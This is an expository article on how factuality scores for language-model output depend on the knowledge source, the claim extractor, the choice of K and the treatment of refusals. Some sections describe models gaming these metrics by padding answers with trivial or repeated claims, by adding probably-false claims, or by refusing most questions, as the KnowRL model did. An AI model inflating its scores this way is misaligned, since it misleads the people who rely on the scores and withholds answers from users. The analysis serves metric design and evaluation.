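# Factuality scores for language-model text and how they depend on the knowledge source, the date of evidence and the counting rules

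## What a factuality score measures

A factuality score is the share of claims in machine-written text that some body of evidence supports. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write equally fluently whether or not their facts are right. A single answer can contain dozens of statements, some true and some invented, and the score summarizes them as one number. Developers publish these numbers for their models. OpenAI, for example, charted the hallucination rates of its GPT-5 models on three sets of fact-seeking prompts, with web browsing switched off. Researchers use the scores to rank models, and some train models to raise them.

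A factuality score depends on the measuring procedure as well as on the text. The same biography will usually score differently when checked against Wikipedia than when checked against a web search.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a particular document, such as an article that the model has to summarize. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) showed that a statement can have one without the other. Its annotators compared one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves and found unsupported material in more than 70 percent of the summaries. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, and a model's summary placed the election in 2016. That year is correct but unfaithful, because the article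 never mentions it. Over 90 percent of what the summarizers added from outside the article was wrong, though these systems dated from 2020 or earlier and were far weaker than today's.

Suppose a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and asks where the Games took place according to the document. The answer "Mars" would be faithful to the document but false, and the true answer, "Paris", would be unfaithful. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives this example along with one about time. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, which is consistent with its training data but wrong by late 2024. Bang and colleagues do not call this a hallucination, because they reserve the word for text that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. Others use the word more loosely. According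 to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), its use has spread from text without grounding in the input to any fluent statement that is false about the world. A factuality score counts "Tokyo" as an error regardless of its origin, provided the evidence is recent enough to show that it is wrong.

A faithfulness check uses the given document as its reference. A factuality check needs a reference outside the model, which Bang and colleagues point out can be hard to define and even controversial. No complete record of the world exists, so in practice the scorer uses a substitute, called the knowledge source, such as a copy of Wikipedia, live web search or a set of medical papers.

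Models can rank differently on the two kinds of test. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document and on short questions that the models had to answer from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1 percent on the documents and 30.6 percent from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 percent on the documents and 57.1 percent from memory. The two tests also differ in length and format, so the gaps in scores don't purely reflect the difference between faithfulness and factuality.

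### Scoring claim by claim

Long answers are hard to grade as a whole because they usually mix correct and incorrect claims. If each claim had an independent 98 percent chance of being right, an answer with 35 claims, about as many as in a ChatGPT biography in 2023, would be free of errors only about half the time (0.98 to the power of 35 is about 0.49). Under pass-or-fail grading, an answer with one error would get the same grade as a complete fabrication.

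Grading sentence by sentence is better but still too coarse. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Earlier researchers had either added a label for partial support, which makes annotators more likely to disagree, or failed the whole sentence if any part of it failed. In the paper's example, the stricter rule would give zero both to a biography with two thirds of its information supported and to one with a tenth supported.

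So they scored claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. A program or a person extracts the claims from the output and checks each one separately. They called these claims "atomic facts", though many turn out to be false. The procedure, described below, has become standard. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets it out formally, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses it for evaluation and to make training data.

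1. The model under test writes an answer to a prompt, for instance a request for somebody's biography. Answers that decline the request, or abstentions, go into a separate count.
2. A second language model splits the answer into claims, usually one sentence at a time. Some extractors keep everything. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, keep only claims that evidence could in principle settle.
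3. A search component looks in the knowledge source for evidence on each claim. Song and colleagues send the claim to Google Search and keep up to ten results. For biographies, the pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* fetches five passages from Wikipedia.
4. A verifier, nowadays a language model, reads the claim next to the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.
5. A formula turns the verdicts into a number. The simplest is factual precision, *P* = *S*/*T*: the supported claims *S* divided by all extracted claims *T*. A combined score, F1@K, also takes into account whether the answer holds at least *K* supported claims.

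For example, one sentence in the data of Min and colleagues lists three television shows in which the performer Ylona Garcia supposedly appeared, and it yields eight claims. Annotators found support for four, including "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show", but not for the two claims that she appeared in the other shows. They marked the last two claims, that those other programmes are TV shows, as irrelevant because they only elaborate on the unsupported appearances.

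"Unsupported" can mean that the evidence contradicts a claim or that it does not settle it. Annotators for Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with the search results for them and judged 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 unsettled. Song and colleagues then merged the contradicted and unsettled claims into a single unsupported class. Under this rule, readers cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model made things up or the evidence was thin. *Stick to What You Know* instead leaves unsettled claims out of the count.

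### The FActScore definition

FActScore, the metric that Min and colleagues introduced, compresses the procedure into two lines:

$$P_C(y)=\frac{s_C(a_1)+s_C(a_2)+\dots+s_C(a_T)}{T}$$

$$\text{FActScore}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[P_C(M(x))\mid M \text{ answers } x\right]$$

Here $y$ is one response, $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the claims in it and $C$ is the knowledge source. The term $s_C(a)$ equals 1 when the source supports claim $a$ and 0 otherwise, so $P_C(y)$ is the factual precision of a single response. The second line averages that precision over a set of prompts, where $M(x)$ is the response of model $M$ to prompt $x$. Each response carries the same weight, regardless of how many claims it contains.

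The condition after the vertical bar limits the average to prompts that the model answered, so a model that declines every hard question is not penalized and probably scores higher. Min and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a model can raise its precision by writing less. They recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims next to the score.

Two invented biographies, A and B, will serve as a running example.

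| | Biography A | Biography B |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims (*T*) | 10 | 4 |
| True claims | 8 | 4 |
| Claims with support from web search | 7 | 4 |
| Claims with support from Wikipedia | 4 | 1 |

Assume that neither source ever supports a false claim. With web search as the knowledge source, A has a precision of 7/10 = 0.7 and B has 4/4 = 1.0. Of A's three unsupported claims, two are false and one is true, but the search found no support for the true one. The formula treats all three the same. B scores higher than A even though it makes four true claims and A makes eight.

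Min and colleagues score claims by whether a source the reader trusts supports them, rather than by whether they are true, because they think sources can conflict and no single global truth is available to check against. To test how much support they missed by using Wikipedia, they took 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and searched the whole web for each. Three of them (10 percent) had support elsewhere, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that appeared in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. They concluded that Wikipedia covers most of the important information about a person. That may be fair for biographies, but 30 claims from one model is a small sample, and the result gives little guidance for other kinds of text.

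The definition also rests on three assumptions. Whether the source supports a claim must be beyond debate. Every claim must matter equally. And the pieces of information in the source must not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair comes reasonably close to meeting all three, but their own data contain exceptions:

- Support is sometimes debatable. Wikipedia has an article titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", about a man widely known for inventing the metal detector, which he in fact only commercialized. Does Wikipedia support the claim that he was an inventor? About 70 percent of the disagreements between annotators came from room for interpretation of this sort.
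- Claims are rarely equal in importance. "ASAP is a TV show" adds as much to the score as the claim that Garcia appeared in it.
- Wikipedia contradicts itself now and then. The text of Tim Fischer's page had him becoming Australia's ambassador to the Holy See in 2009, and a table on the same page had 2008.

For open-ended or contested subjects, or for sources that often conflict, Min and colleagues consider the metric inapplicable.

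### The 2023 human study

Min and colleagues had human annotators do the scoring before automating it. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, covering a range of nationalities and levels of fame. Three commercial systems wrote a biography of each person: InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two OpenAI models that answered without a search engine, and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with one. One group of annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims. Freelance fact-checkers then labelled each claim against English Wikipedia, at a total cost of about four dollars per biography. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 96 percent of the claims for InstructGPT, 90 percent for ChatGPT and 88 percent for PerplexityAI.

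| System | Claims per response | Supported (%) | Not supported (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Abstained (%) | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 58.3 |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 71.5 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. ChatGPT's 58.3 is its 50.0 divided by the 85.8 percent of prompts it answered, so irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator and counted as failures. Excluding them would raise PerplexityAI's score to about 85. Counting abstentions as zero would lower ChatGPT's score to 50.0 and halve its lead over InstructGPT. The three systems would keep the same order under both changes, but the gaps between them would change.

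PerplexityAI's score of 71.5 surprised Min and colleagues, since a system with web access could have scored 100 by copying the right Wikipedia page. They examined 30 of its unsupported claims. Ten each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence. For example, PerplexityAI's biography of the baseball player Eric Hacker called him Pitcher of the Year, while Wikipedia has Pitcher of the Week. Seven were marked unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention them. Neither the actress Julia Faye's page nor the page for *Cleopatra* lists her as appearing in the film, and the annotators took that as evidence against the claim that she did. Three were annotator mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong.

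Precision also depended heavily on the subject. ChatGPT's fell from 80 percent to 16 percent as the people became more obscure, and all three systems did worse towards the end of a biography than at its start. These numbers are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the prompts are still used, and one of the three prompt sets in OpenAI's GPT-5 chart is labelled FActScore.

### Short answers and answer keys

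The main alternative scores whole answers to short questions instead of individual claims. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions that each have a single indisputable answer. The judge, again a language model, compares each response with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer in the key is Wout Weghorst. "Weghorst, and I think van Dijk scored too" would be marked incorrect, and "I don't know" would be marked not attempted.

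This kind of scoring doesn't require extracting claims or retrieving evidence. People consulted the evidence once, when they wrote the answer key, and kept a question only if two of them had independently reached the same answer. Based on a later check of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the benchmark is faulty. The benchmark covers only short questions, and they leave open whether a model that does well on these also writes accurate long answers.

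In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested whether models are as accurate in long answers as in short ones. They asked 16 models the same 3,000 questions twice, once singly and once in bundles of five that called for a longer answer. Almost every model did better on the single questions. Within the bundles, accuracy fell from 51.3 percent on the first fact requested to 30.1 percent on the fifth, which is consistent with the decline that Min and colleagues saw over the course of a biography. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the drop may differ in size for the strongest systems. Still, a short-answer score is poor evidence of accuracy in long answers until someone has measured both.

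Amatya, Setty and colleagues measured both in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They applied five published factuality training methods (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH) separately to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with downloadable weights. For long answers, they gave the five trained models and the original 495 biography prompts and 253 general fact-seeking instructions (Alpaca-Fact), then scored the output with VeriScore, using ten web results per claim. For short answers, they used 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions, with OpenAI's gpt-4o as judge. They ran each method only once, on a smaller budget than in its original paper, so the study is better evidence about scoring than about the methods. They also varied the scoring of the same answers by swapping web search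 for Wikipedia, replacing the judge, changing *K* and filtering out irrelevant claims. Two of them then labelled 300 claims by hand to see how often the automatic verdicts were right.

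## Splitting a text into claims

The extraction step decides how many claims a text contains, so it sets the denominator *T* of factual precision before any fact-checking begins. A sentence has no single correct number of claims. For example, GPT-4 wrote in one sentence that the mathematician John Nash had a natural aptitude for mathematics from a young age and earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in the subject, both in 1948, from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran this sentence through several extractors in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. The prompt from WiCE, a dataset for checking claims in Wikipedia, produced four claims, and the FActScore prompt produced nine.

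Suppose a knowledge source supports everything in the sentence except the year. The four WiCE claims cover the aptitude, the bachelor's degree (with subject, school and year), the master's degree (with the same details) and the school's change of name. Both degree claims contain the year, so precision is 2/4 = 0.5. The nine FActScore claims add details step by step, from "Nash earned his bachelor's degree in mathematics" to a long claim with both degrees, the school and the year. Only that long claim contains the year, so precision is 8/9, or about 0.89.

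Finer splitting doesn't always raise the score. If the school is wrong instead of the year, three of the nine FActScore claims fail. Wanner and colleagues also wrote their own prompt, R-ND. Its examples break sentences into properties of one thing and relations between two, an idea they took from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism. R-ND also splits the Nash sentence into nine claims, but three contain the year and only one places his degrees at the school.

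| Extractor | Claims | Precision if only the year is wrong | Precision if only the school is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FActScore prompt | 9 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| R-ND prompt | 9 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Split by hand | 12 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

An error costs more when the extractor repeats the wrong detail in more claims. The same thing happens between sentences. If sentence $j$ yields $n_j$ claims and the source supports a share $p_j$ of them, the precision of the whole text is

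$$P=\frac{\sum_j n_j\,p_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

so each sentence has a weight proportional to its number of claims. Put a fully supported Nash sentence next to a sentence with two supported claims out of four. With the WiCE list, precision is (4 + 2)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. With nine claims for Nash it is (9 + 2)/(9 + 4), or about 0.85, although the text and the evidence are the same.

### The same biographies under different extractors

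Wanner and colleagues measured the effect on biographies that Min and colleagues had released in 2023, in which each of 12 models described 500 people. They left the text unchanged. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct split the sentences under five prompts. A sixth method, PredPatt, split sentences by their grammar and used the language model only to make the pieces readable. The same verifier then checked every list of claims against Wikipedia. The table omits one prompt, which used FActScore's examples with a different instruction and gave nearly the same results as FActScore's prompt.

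| Extractor | Claims per biography | Claims that their own sentence supports (DecompScore) | Average FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-ND prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |

Across the prompts, the number of claims more than doubled, but the average score changed by only 2.3 points. PredPatt scored far lower because it often produced statements that the text did not contain. From a mention of civil rights it produced "Rights are civil", and from the Nash sentence it produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." The verifier then searched Wikipedia for these statements and usually didn't find them.

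PredPatt also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4 came first under every prompt, but third under PredPatt with 35.6 percent, behind ChatGPT (36.8) and the open model Alpaca 65B (36.5). About 17 percent of the claims that PredPatt extracted from GPT-4's biographies were not supported by the sentence they came from, compared with 6 percent for Alpaca 65B, so GPT-4 lost points for the extractor's mistakes.

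Closely matched models changed order even under sensible prompts. Alpaca 65B scored 3.3 points higher than InstructGPT with the FActScore prompt but 0.4 points lower with the WiCE prompt. When Wanner and colleagues cut the fixed examples in the FActScore prompt from seven to one, the average over all 12 models barely changed, but Vicuna 13B overtook Vicuna 7B. Gaps of one or two points between models therefore mean little unless they appear with more than one extractor.

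The scores come from 2023 models and are now out of date. Wanner and colleagues also left refusals in the data and split them into claims like any other text, which probably explains why ChatGPT scored 52.2 percent with the FActScore prompt, when Min and colleagues had reported 60.4 percent for their automatic version.

### DecompScore and the value of more claims

To choose between extractors, Wanner and colleagues introduced DecompScore, the average number of claims per biography that the original sentence supports:

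$$\text{DecompScore}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{T_n}s_{z_i}(a_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of biographies, $T_n$ is the number of claims in biography $n$, and $z_i$ is the sentence from which the extractor took claim $a_i$. The term $s$ is a yes-or-no verdict as in FActScore, except that the claim is checked against $z_i$ instead of Wikipedia. Claims from a false sentence can still count, because DecompScore tests the extractor and not the facts. WiCE's prompt scored lowest at 20.0 and R-ND highest at 42.3, which is why Wanner and colleagues prefer R-ND. R-ND gave a lower FActScore than most of the other methods, but they do not count this against it because a high FActScore does not indicate good splitting.

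They argue that splitting a text into many small claims makes errors easier to locate. If a claim contains only a date, a failed check means that the date lacks support, but if it combines two degrees, a school and a year, any of the four could lack support.

But a higher count isn't always an improvement. An extractor that listed every claim twice would double its DecompScore without adding any information. The FActScore list for Nash comes close to this, with one claim for each degree and another for both together. Trivial claims also raise the count, and the hand-written examples in the R-ND prompt include "He has music" and "Taylor Swift is an artist." Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows the right DecompScore for a given passage, because no reference lists exist.

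The measure also doesn't directly show what an extractor has left out. For a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy, Wanner and colleagues wrote 15 claims by hand, while the prompts produced between five and eight. According to the original sentence, his films captivate and inspire both audiences and filmmakers. FActScore's prompt kept only the claims that they captivate audiences and inspire filmmakers. An omitted claim cannot lower the factuality score, even if it is false.

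Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that isn't supported by the sentence it was extracted from. This takes little work and removes mistakes such as "Rights are civil", but scores still depend on the extraction prompt. After filtering, the average FActScores under the five prompts ranged from 35.6 to 38.0 percent, as wide a range as before.

### Which statements count as claims

Extractors also differ in what they take from a text. FActScore's extractor takes every claim, one sentence at a time, and leaves pronouns as they are. "His notable film credits include The Game" would be useless for a web search, but FActScore can check it because the verifier already has the name of the person whose Wikipedia article it consults.

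SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator from 2024, uses web search and therefore adds two steps. According to Song and colleagues, who built VeriScore as an alternative, it works as follows:

1. A model extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, plus a short description of the task.
2. A separate model call for each claim replaces vague references such as "he" with names.
3. Another call decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check.

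Processing 100 claims with GPT-4 took 35 minutes without parallel processing. When Song and colleagues tried the procedure on five texts, the relevance check removed 11 percent of 211 claims, but 58 percent of those removed were relevant. One gave the construction date of an Italian castle, in an answer about beautiful castles. The other removed items were tautologies or not claims at all, and should never have been listed. The test was small and was run by the makers of a competing metric, but it shows that a filter meant to remove irrelevant claims from the denominator can also remove relevant ones.

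VeriScore selects claims during extraction. Its extractor keeps only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the times, places and other details needed to identify it, and ignores advice, opinion and fiction. To resolve references, the extractor uses up to three sentences before the current one, one sentence after it, and the question, if there is one.

Song and colleagues had three annotators compare VeriScore's list of claims with SAFE's for 15 texts from each of eight datasets, which makes 360 judgments. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26, and in 19 of those the preference was marginal. But Song and colleagues had told them to choose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore's prompt is designed to produce. The comparison also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time. The test shows that VeriScore's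 extractor follows its rule well, but not that the final scores are closer to the truth.

The rule of extracting only verifiable claims matters most outside biographies. VeriScore found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies, 2.24 in its answers to LongFact's prompts about objects and concepts, and 2.31 in its continuations of non-fiction books. The ratio was 1.90 for history questions, 1.71 for explanations aimed at lay readers, 1.00 for questions about current or fixed facts, and 0.92 for ordinary chatbot conversations. In creative stories it was only 0.03. These stories averaged 34 sentences, or about one verifiable claim per story, so a story's precision would usually be either 0 or 1. An extractor that takes every statement would also extract the fictional events, and many of these would be counted as errors.

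The drawback of VeriScore's approach is that its claims are longer. It treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim, and the evidence has to support every part. In a sample of lay explanations, claims averaged 12 words, against 7 in FActScore's biographies. Some claims are hard to split further. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a 1968 karate victory solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A verifier could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether one had solidified the other. Verifiers often mark such claims as unsupported because no search result states the connection.

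### Duplicate and trivial claims

If extraction counts every claim, a model can raise its precision by adding statements that are sure to be supported. Web search supports seven of the ten claims in Biography A from the running example. Adding ten claims such as "She is a person" raises precision from 0.7 to 17/20 = 0.85, although the text still contains the same two false claims. Paraphrasing a single safe fact ten times has the same effect.

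Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that filling a text with trivial or repeated facts can raise its factuality score. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write biographies of each kind and scored the results for 112 people. Both kinds scored more than 20 points higher than the model's normal biographies. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2 percent with trivial facts.

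| Biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Trivial facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 |

Core, their remedy, sits between the extractor and the verifier and selects a subset of the claims. A language-inference model first tests every pair of claims to see whether one entails the other, meaning that if the first is true the second must be too. Another model then gives each claim a weight for how informative it is. Core chooses the set with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another:

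$$\max_{x}\;\sum_i w_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i\in\{0,1\},\quad x_i+x_j\le 1 \text{ if } a_i \text{ entails } a_j \text{ or } a_j \text{ entails } a_i$$

$$w_i=\min_{h\in H}\big(-\log p(a_i\mid h)\big)$$

The variable $x_i$ is 1 if Core keeps claim $a_i$. The set $H$ contains statements that hold for almost anyone in the domain, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A claim that is nearly certain given one of these statements has a weight close to zero, and Core leaves out claims that the statements entail. Core also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from their source sentences.

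A text about the astronaut Michael Collins might yield four claims: that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he held that role for Apollo 11 in 1969. Each longer claim entails the shorter ones, so Core keeps only one of the four. The longest gets the most weight, as it is the hardest to guess. This selection also prevents a text from gaining credit by hedging. If a text says a coin landed both heads and tails, and the extractor splits this into two claims, one of them is true. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the text scores zero.

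Core seems to work against the tricks it was built to stop, since it cut the score of GPT-2 biographies full of trivial facts from 82.2 percent to 0.7 percent. It can also lower the score of honest text. Normal biographies lost 0.4 points under SAFE and 4.4 under FActScore, while normal medical answers lost 12.1 points under SAFE. One likely reason is that Core prefers long, informative claims, which undoes some of the fine splitting that DecompScore rewards. From FActScore's list for Nash, Core might well keep only the claim about aptitude from a young age and the longest claim about the degree. A wrong year would then give a precision of 1/2 instead of 8/9. Jiang and colleagues also warn that Core depends on its inference models and won't stop every way of gaming the score.

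Such claims can appear even when nobody is gaming the metric. In the comparison of factuality training methods by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore counted two supported claims in a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers that differed only in reading "a community leader" and "an community leader". It also extracted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and marked them as supported. In the human audit, both annotators judged 24 of the 300 claims not to be claims at all. The audit sample was balanced across verdicts, so 8 percent is not an estimate for VeriScore's output as a whole, but the extractor clearly doesn't always keep to verifiable claims. True but off-topic claims are a separate problem, for which scorers use a relevance filter.

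### Variation between runs

The same extractor can produce different lists of claims from the same text. Amatya and colleagues ran the scoring twice on the same responses and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. A single reworded or missing claim makes two lists differ, so this figure alone doesn't show how much the scores changed. The researchers used paired tests to compare models on the same prompts, but they note that pairing does not remove the extraction noise.

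They give a better idea of the size of the problem by using another pipeline, SAFE, to evaluate one model twice on 64 prompts. The two F1@100 scores differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to +5.0. That difference includes noise from the search and the verifier as well as from extraction. With so few prompts, a gain of one or two points could come from the scoring alone.

Replacing the extractor with a smaller model trained to copy it also changes the extracted claims. Song and colleagues trained a small Mistral model to imitate GPT-4's extraction, and the two models' outputs matched exactly on 43.7 percent of 300 test sentences. Where they differed, the reviewers found the quality close, with GPT-4 slightly better. Two reasonable lists can contain different numbers of claims, which changes the denominator of the score, so a published score should be reported with the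 exact extractor used and ideally the spread over several runs.

### Newer extractors

Recent work judges extractors by whether their claims lead the verifier to the right verdict. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* introduced DAD, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B trained to split text into claims. It first learned from examples generated by a much larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct formatting, for leading a fixed verifier to the right verdict, and for meeting a checklist that included keeping the necessary details and adding nothing new.

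The test covered six settings in which people had labelled sentences, longer passages or whole responses as supported or not. Macro-F1 averages performance on the two labels, so a system can't score well by calling everything supported.

| Extractor | Average claims per input | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.92 | 65.51 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.33 | 69.76 |
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 65.91 |
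| DAD | 8.14 | 71.75 |

The longest and shortest lists of claims both did worse than those in between. Human raters found FActScore's lists complete but almost never free of overlap. DyDecomp, an earlier trained system that decides only whether to split, split too little. On long responses from Microsoft's Copilot, it recognized 94 percent of the supported responses but only 8 percent of the unsupported ones, probably because a search based on a long mixed passage rarely finds evidence against a single detail. DyDecomp also used a different verifier, so comparing it with DAD doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

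DAD leads VeriScore's prompt by only two points. On FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers about world knowledge, DAD scored 67.2 percent, below the 68.6 percent of the untrained model with the same prompt. When the training reward left out the checklist and the worked examples, the extractor learned to make fewer, coarser claims, which helped on biographies but lowered the FELM score to 64.9 percent. The best level of detail evidently depends on the verifier and the kind of text, which is evidence against a universal rule that finer claims are better.

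*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where possible. The system picks out the sentences worth checking and draws a graph for each one, linking any two entities that the sentence connects in a checkable way. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it checks the links one by one and counts the sentence as refuted if any link is refuted. If none is refuted but some remain unsettled, the system rewrites those parts as short claims and searches again.

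Wang and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks, including a new one with 5,020 labelled sentences from 380 model responses, and reported the best average score across five groups of underlying models. The approach avoids much of the overlap and lost context that come with long lists of claims, but it brings back the all-or-nothing grading of sentences that Min and colleagues wanted to avoid.

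## Turning verdicts into a score

Even when the claims and the verdicts on them are fixed, the counting rules can change a model's score and its place in a ranking. Factual precision takes no account of how much a response contains, which is why Biography B from the running example beats Biography A under web search. F1@K, a formula that VeriScore took over from SAFE, combines precision with a measure of recall:

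$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

Here $S$ and $T$ are the supported and extracted claims, as before, and $K$ is the number of supported claims that a response needs for full recall. A response without any supported claims scores zero. Putting the first two expressions into the third gives a shorter form:

$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{T+\max(S,K)}$$

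| | Biography A (*S* = 7, *T* = 10) | Biography B (*S* = 4, *T* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| F1@5 | 14/(10 + 7) = 0.82 | 8/(4 + 5) = 0.89 |
| F1@20 | 14/(10 + 20) = 0.47 | 8/(4 + 20) = 0.33 |

B scores higher than A at *K* = 5, but the order changes at *K* = 6, and A scores higher at *K* = 20.

The short form also shows that, while a response has fewer than *K* supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above $S/(T+K)$, which is half the current F1@K. At *K* = 20, any extra claim with a better than 23 percent chance of support would raise Biography A's expected score. So F1@K removes the advantage of saying very little, but a model can raise its expected score by adding claims that are probably false. Once a response has *K* supported claims, recall cannot rise, and another supported claim helps only by improving precision.

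### The choice of K

No one can list everything a good biography should contain, so *K* is a convention. Song and colleagues set it separately for each kind of prompt, at the median number of claims in responses from all the models they tested. The medians were 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations, 26 for biographies and 32 for LongFact.

A median of this kind makes every model's score depend on the other models in the comparison. Adding several models that write long responses raises the median, which lowers recall for every response with fewer than *K* supported claims, even though the response itself is unchanged. Amatya and colleagues measured this effect by scoring the same biographies with values of *K* taken from different groups of models.

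| Models that determined *K* | *K* | Untrained base model | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| Ten | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| Nine | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| Six | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
| One | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

*K* was lowest in the first row because FAITH answers in a word or two, which lowered the median. The base model's score fell by 0.11 between the first row and the last. At *K* = 20, it was within 0.03 of every trained model that answered at length. The ranking on biographies stayed the same throughout, probably because most of these models write answers of similar length, unlike A and B.

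Small changes in *K* can still affect a conclusion. When Amatya and colleagues added one more training run to the pool, the median for biographies rose from 20 to 23, and the only statistically significant F1@K gain over the base model disappeared. They therefore fixed *K* at 20 for biographies and 19 for general instructions.

A fixed *K* makes scores independent of the other models, but the choice of *K* is still arbitrary. Some researchers use F1@100 for everything. In one of the tests by Amatya and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 46 claims per response. Even if every claim in a response of that length were supported, its F1@100 would be only 92/146, or 0.63.

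*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) avoids the problem in tasks where the prompt lists the claims to include, though most prompts have no such list. In those tasks, *K* is the number of listed claims, and recall is the share of them that appears in the response.

### Refusals and empty answers

A response that makes no claims has a precision of 0/0, so the scorer has to choose a value for it. Amatya and colleagues chose zero, which gave FAITH a precision of 0.101 on the general instructions. Leaving out the responses without claims raises the figure to 0.781. The ratio of the two figures shows that only about 13 percent of FAITH's responses contained a claim, so the higher figure describes a small part of what the model wrote.

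Refusals cause a similar problem in short-answer tests. KnowRL's developers exclude them from the denominator when calculating accuracy. Amatya and colleagues used this method on 500 SimpleQA questions to compare the published KnowRL model with the model its developers started from. The starting model refused 51 questions and got 9 of the other 449 right, for an accuracy of 2.00 percent. KnowRL refused 465 and got 2 of the other 35 right, so its accuracy was higher, at 5.71 percent, even though it gave fewer correct answers.

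The same counts give different results under other common rules:

| Counting rule | Starting model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of attempted questions | 2.00% | 5.71% |
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| F-score (harmonic mean of the two above) | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Correct minus incorrect, as a share of all questions | −86.2% | −6.2% |

KnowRL does better than the starting model under two of the rules and worse under the other two. It gave 33 wrong answers, compared with 440 from the starting model, which benefits anyone who would have acted on the wrong answers. But there is no sign that it contains more knowledge, and two correct answers are too few to estimate accuracy reliably.

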